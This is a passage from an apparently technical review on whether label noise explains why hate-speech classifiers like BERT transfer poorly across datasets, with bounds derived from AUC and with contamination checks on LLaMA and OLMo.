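These scores limit how much random noise there can be in the target's test labels. Add the share of "hate" labels that are wrong to the share of "not hate" labels that are wrong, and call the sum *s*. If the errors are random within each class, then:

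measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − s) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Even a perfect classifier would have an AUC of only 1 − *s*/2. One classifier averaged 0.914, so *s* can be at most about 0.17. At that value, the source-trained BERT's true AUC would be 0.5 + 0.172 ÷ 0.828, or 0.71. Correcting every label in the target's test set would therefore raise BERT's AUC from 0.672 to 0.71 at best, which leaves most of its shortfall unexplained.

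The 0.914 came from a model trained on the target dataset's annotations, so part of it could reflect those annotators' habits. LLaMA's 0.874 avoids that problem. Using that figure instead allows an *s* of 0.25, which puts the source-trained BERT at 0.73 and leaves the conclusion much the same.

### Checking that argument

The team left out most of the posts in Davidson and HateXplain that were offensive but not hateful. Labels are least reliable on such borderline posts, so the remaining posts are easier to classify than the full datasets. LLaMA's score of 0.945 on Davidson partly reflects how well it recognises swearing.

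The case is weaker for HatEval, which had no such class to remove. The source-trained BERT averaged 0.680 on HatEval, compared with 0.868 for the best classifiers. By the same formula, correcting all random errors would raise BERT to about 0.74, making up at most a third of the difference. This is a maximum because it assumes that any shortfall from a perfect score comes entirely from wrong labels and not from the models' limits.

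HatEval's official test set is harder still. LLaMA scored 0.763 on it, while BERT scored only 0.657 and 0.683, even after learning from LLaMA and from 2,000 human labels drawn from HatEval's training data. Human labels helped when the test tweets came from the same collection, but did not raise BERT to LLaMA's level when the test set differed.

The web text used to train LLaMA-3 may have included the three datasets, which were already public. If the model had memorised their labels, its high scores would not be evidence about label noise. Meta has not published the training data, so Shubeli and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo, an open model whose training texts anyone can search. OLMo's seven-billion-parameter version averaged 0.873, almost the same as LLaMA's score.

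They found that 56% of the Davidson test texts, 60% of HatEval's and 34% of HateXplain's also occur in OLMo's training data. Almost all of these matches are in general web text. Fewer than 1% of the test texts appear in OLMo's later training on instructions, where they mostly come with labels. OLMo was not consistently more accurate on the texts it could have seen. This makes it unlikely that OLMo memorised the labels, but doesn't rule it out, because those texts also differ from the rest in other ways.

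For a cleaner test, they used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about different groups that people had rated for toxicity. They removed every statement that matched OLMo's training data, either in full or in any run of 13 words. On the remaining 880, OLMo scored 0.870, while BERT trained on one of the other three datasets averaged 0.632. So a language model can predict labels it has not seen, and the gap is as large as before. ToxiGen's statements are less like real comments than those in the other datasets, which may make its labels easier to predict.

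The formula covers only random errors, so it can't detect mistakes that LLaMA and the annotators share, such as breaking the dataset's rules by labelling insults to a political party as hate. The comparison therefore can't rule out partisan labels that match a common view of what hate is. Such labels would lower a classifier's score only if it had learned a different view of hate from its training data.

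The last possibility is that the target's labels are fine but BERT learned badly from a noisy source. The teaching experiment is evidence against this, though not decisive. LLaMA's confident answers contradicted 24% of HatEval's human labels and a larger share of HateXplain's, yet BERT still reached an AUC of at least 0.844 on HateXplain after learning from LLaMA's answers. However, nearly all the HateXplain contradictions were false alarms, and AUC can stay high despite one-sided errors that a moderator would notice when choosing a threshold.

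The one-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a weaker teacher, got 41% of its confident labels wrong, yet BERT's average score rose from 0.672 to 0.766 when trained on those labels. On ToxiGen, however, this small model ranked harmless statements above hateful ones more often than not, and the score of the BERT it taught fell from 0.632 to 0.371. Bad training labels can make a classifier much worse when the errors follow a pattern.

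Correcting more errors in the training data made little difference to performance. When the team used its 2,000 purchased labels on comments where BERT and LLaMA disagreed, 27% of them replaced a wrong label, and the average AUC was 0.906. When it chose comments at random, the figures were 19% and 0.899.

### What the target's text and labels add

BERT gained much less from the target's text alone than from LLaMA's answers. Shubeli and colleagues tried two methods that trained BERT to predict missing words in the target's comments, without any labels, and these averaged 0.711 and 0.715. Training BERT on its own confident guesses about the target lowered the average to 0.647, because it repeated what it had learned from the source. LLaMA's answers reflect a broader idea of hate than BERT can learn from a few thousand comments from one team.

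With 200 human labels from the target dataset and without LLaMA's answers, BERT's score rose from 0.672 to 0.765, and with 2,000 it reached 0.891. When 2,000 human labels were added to LLaMA's answers, BERT beat the best result without human labels by about 0.07 on HatEval, 0.02 on HateXplain and 0.005 on Davidson. HatEval has the narrowest rules of the three, but BERT may also have learned its annotators' habits, and these scores can't separate the effects of the rules and the habits.

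Classifiers trained on machine labels can also outperform those trained on human labels within a single dataset. Hakimi and colleagues trained some German classifiers on 3,800 TikTok comments, each labelled by one crowd worker, and others on about 25,000 labelled by GPT-5.2. On the same human-labelled test comments, the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better, at about a tenth of the cost. The advantage held only when GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the crowd workers. The test labels were fairly sound, since an expert who re-read 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers agreed with the majority on 88%. The machine-labelled training set was more than six times as large, so the better scores don't show that its labels were cleaner.

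None of these teams measured noise in the source directly by relabelling a source dataset and then testing the classifier on a target that another team had labelled. Careful annotators could relabel Davidson's training tweets under Davidson's own rules, and a second group could relabel them under HatEval's. Researchers could then train a classifier on each version and test both on HatEval's test tweets. Any gain from the first version would come from removing errors, and any further gain from the second would come from matching HatEval's rules.
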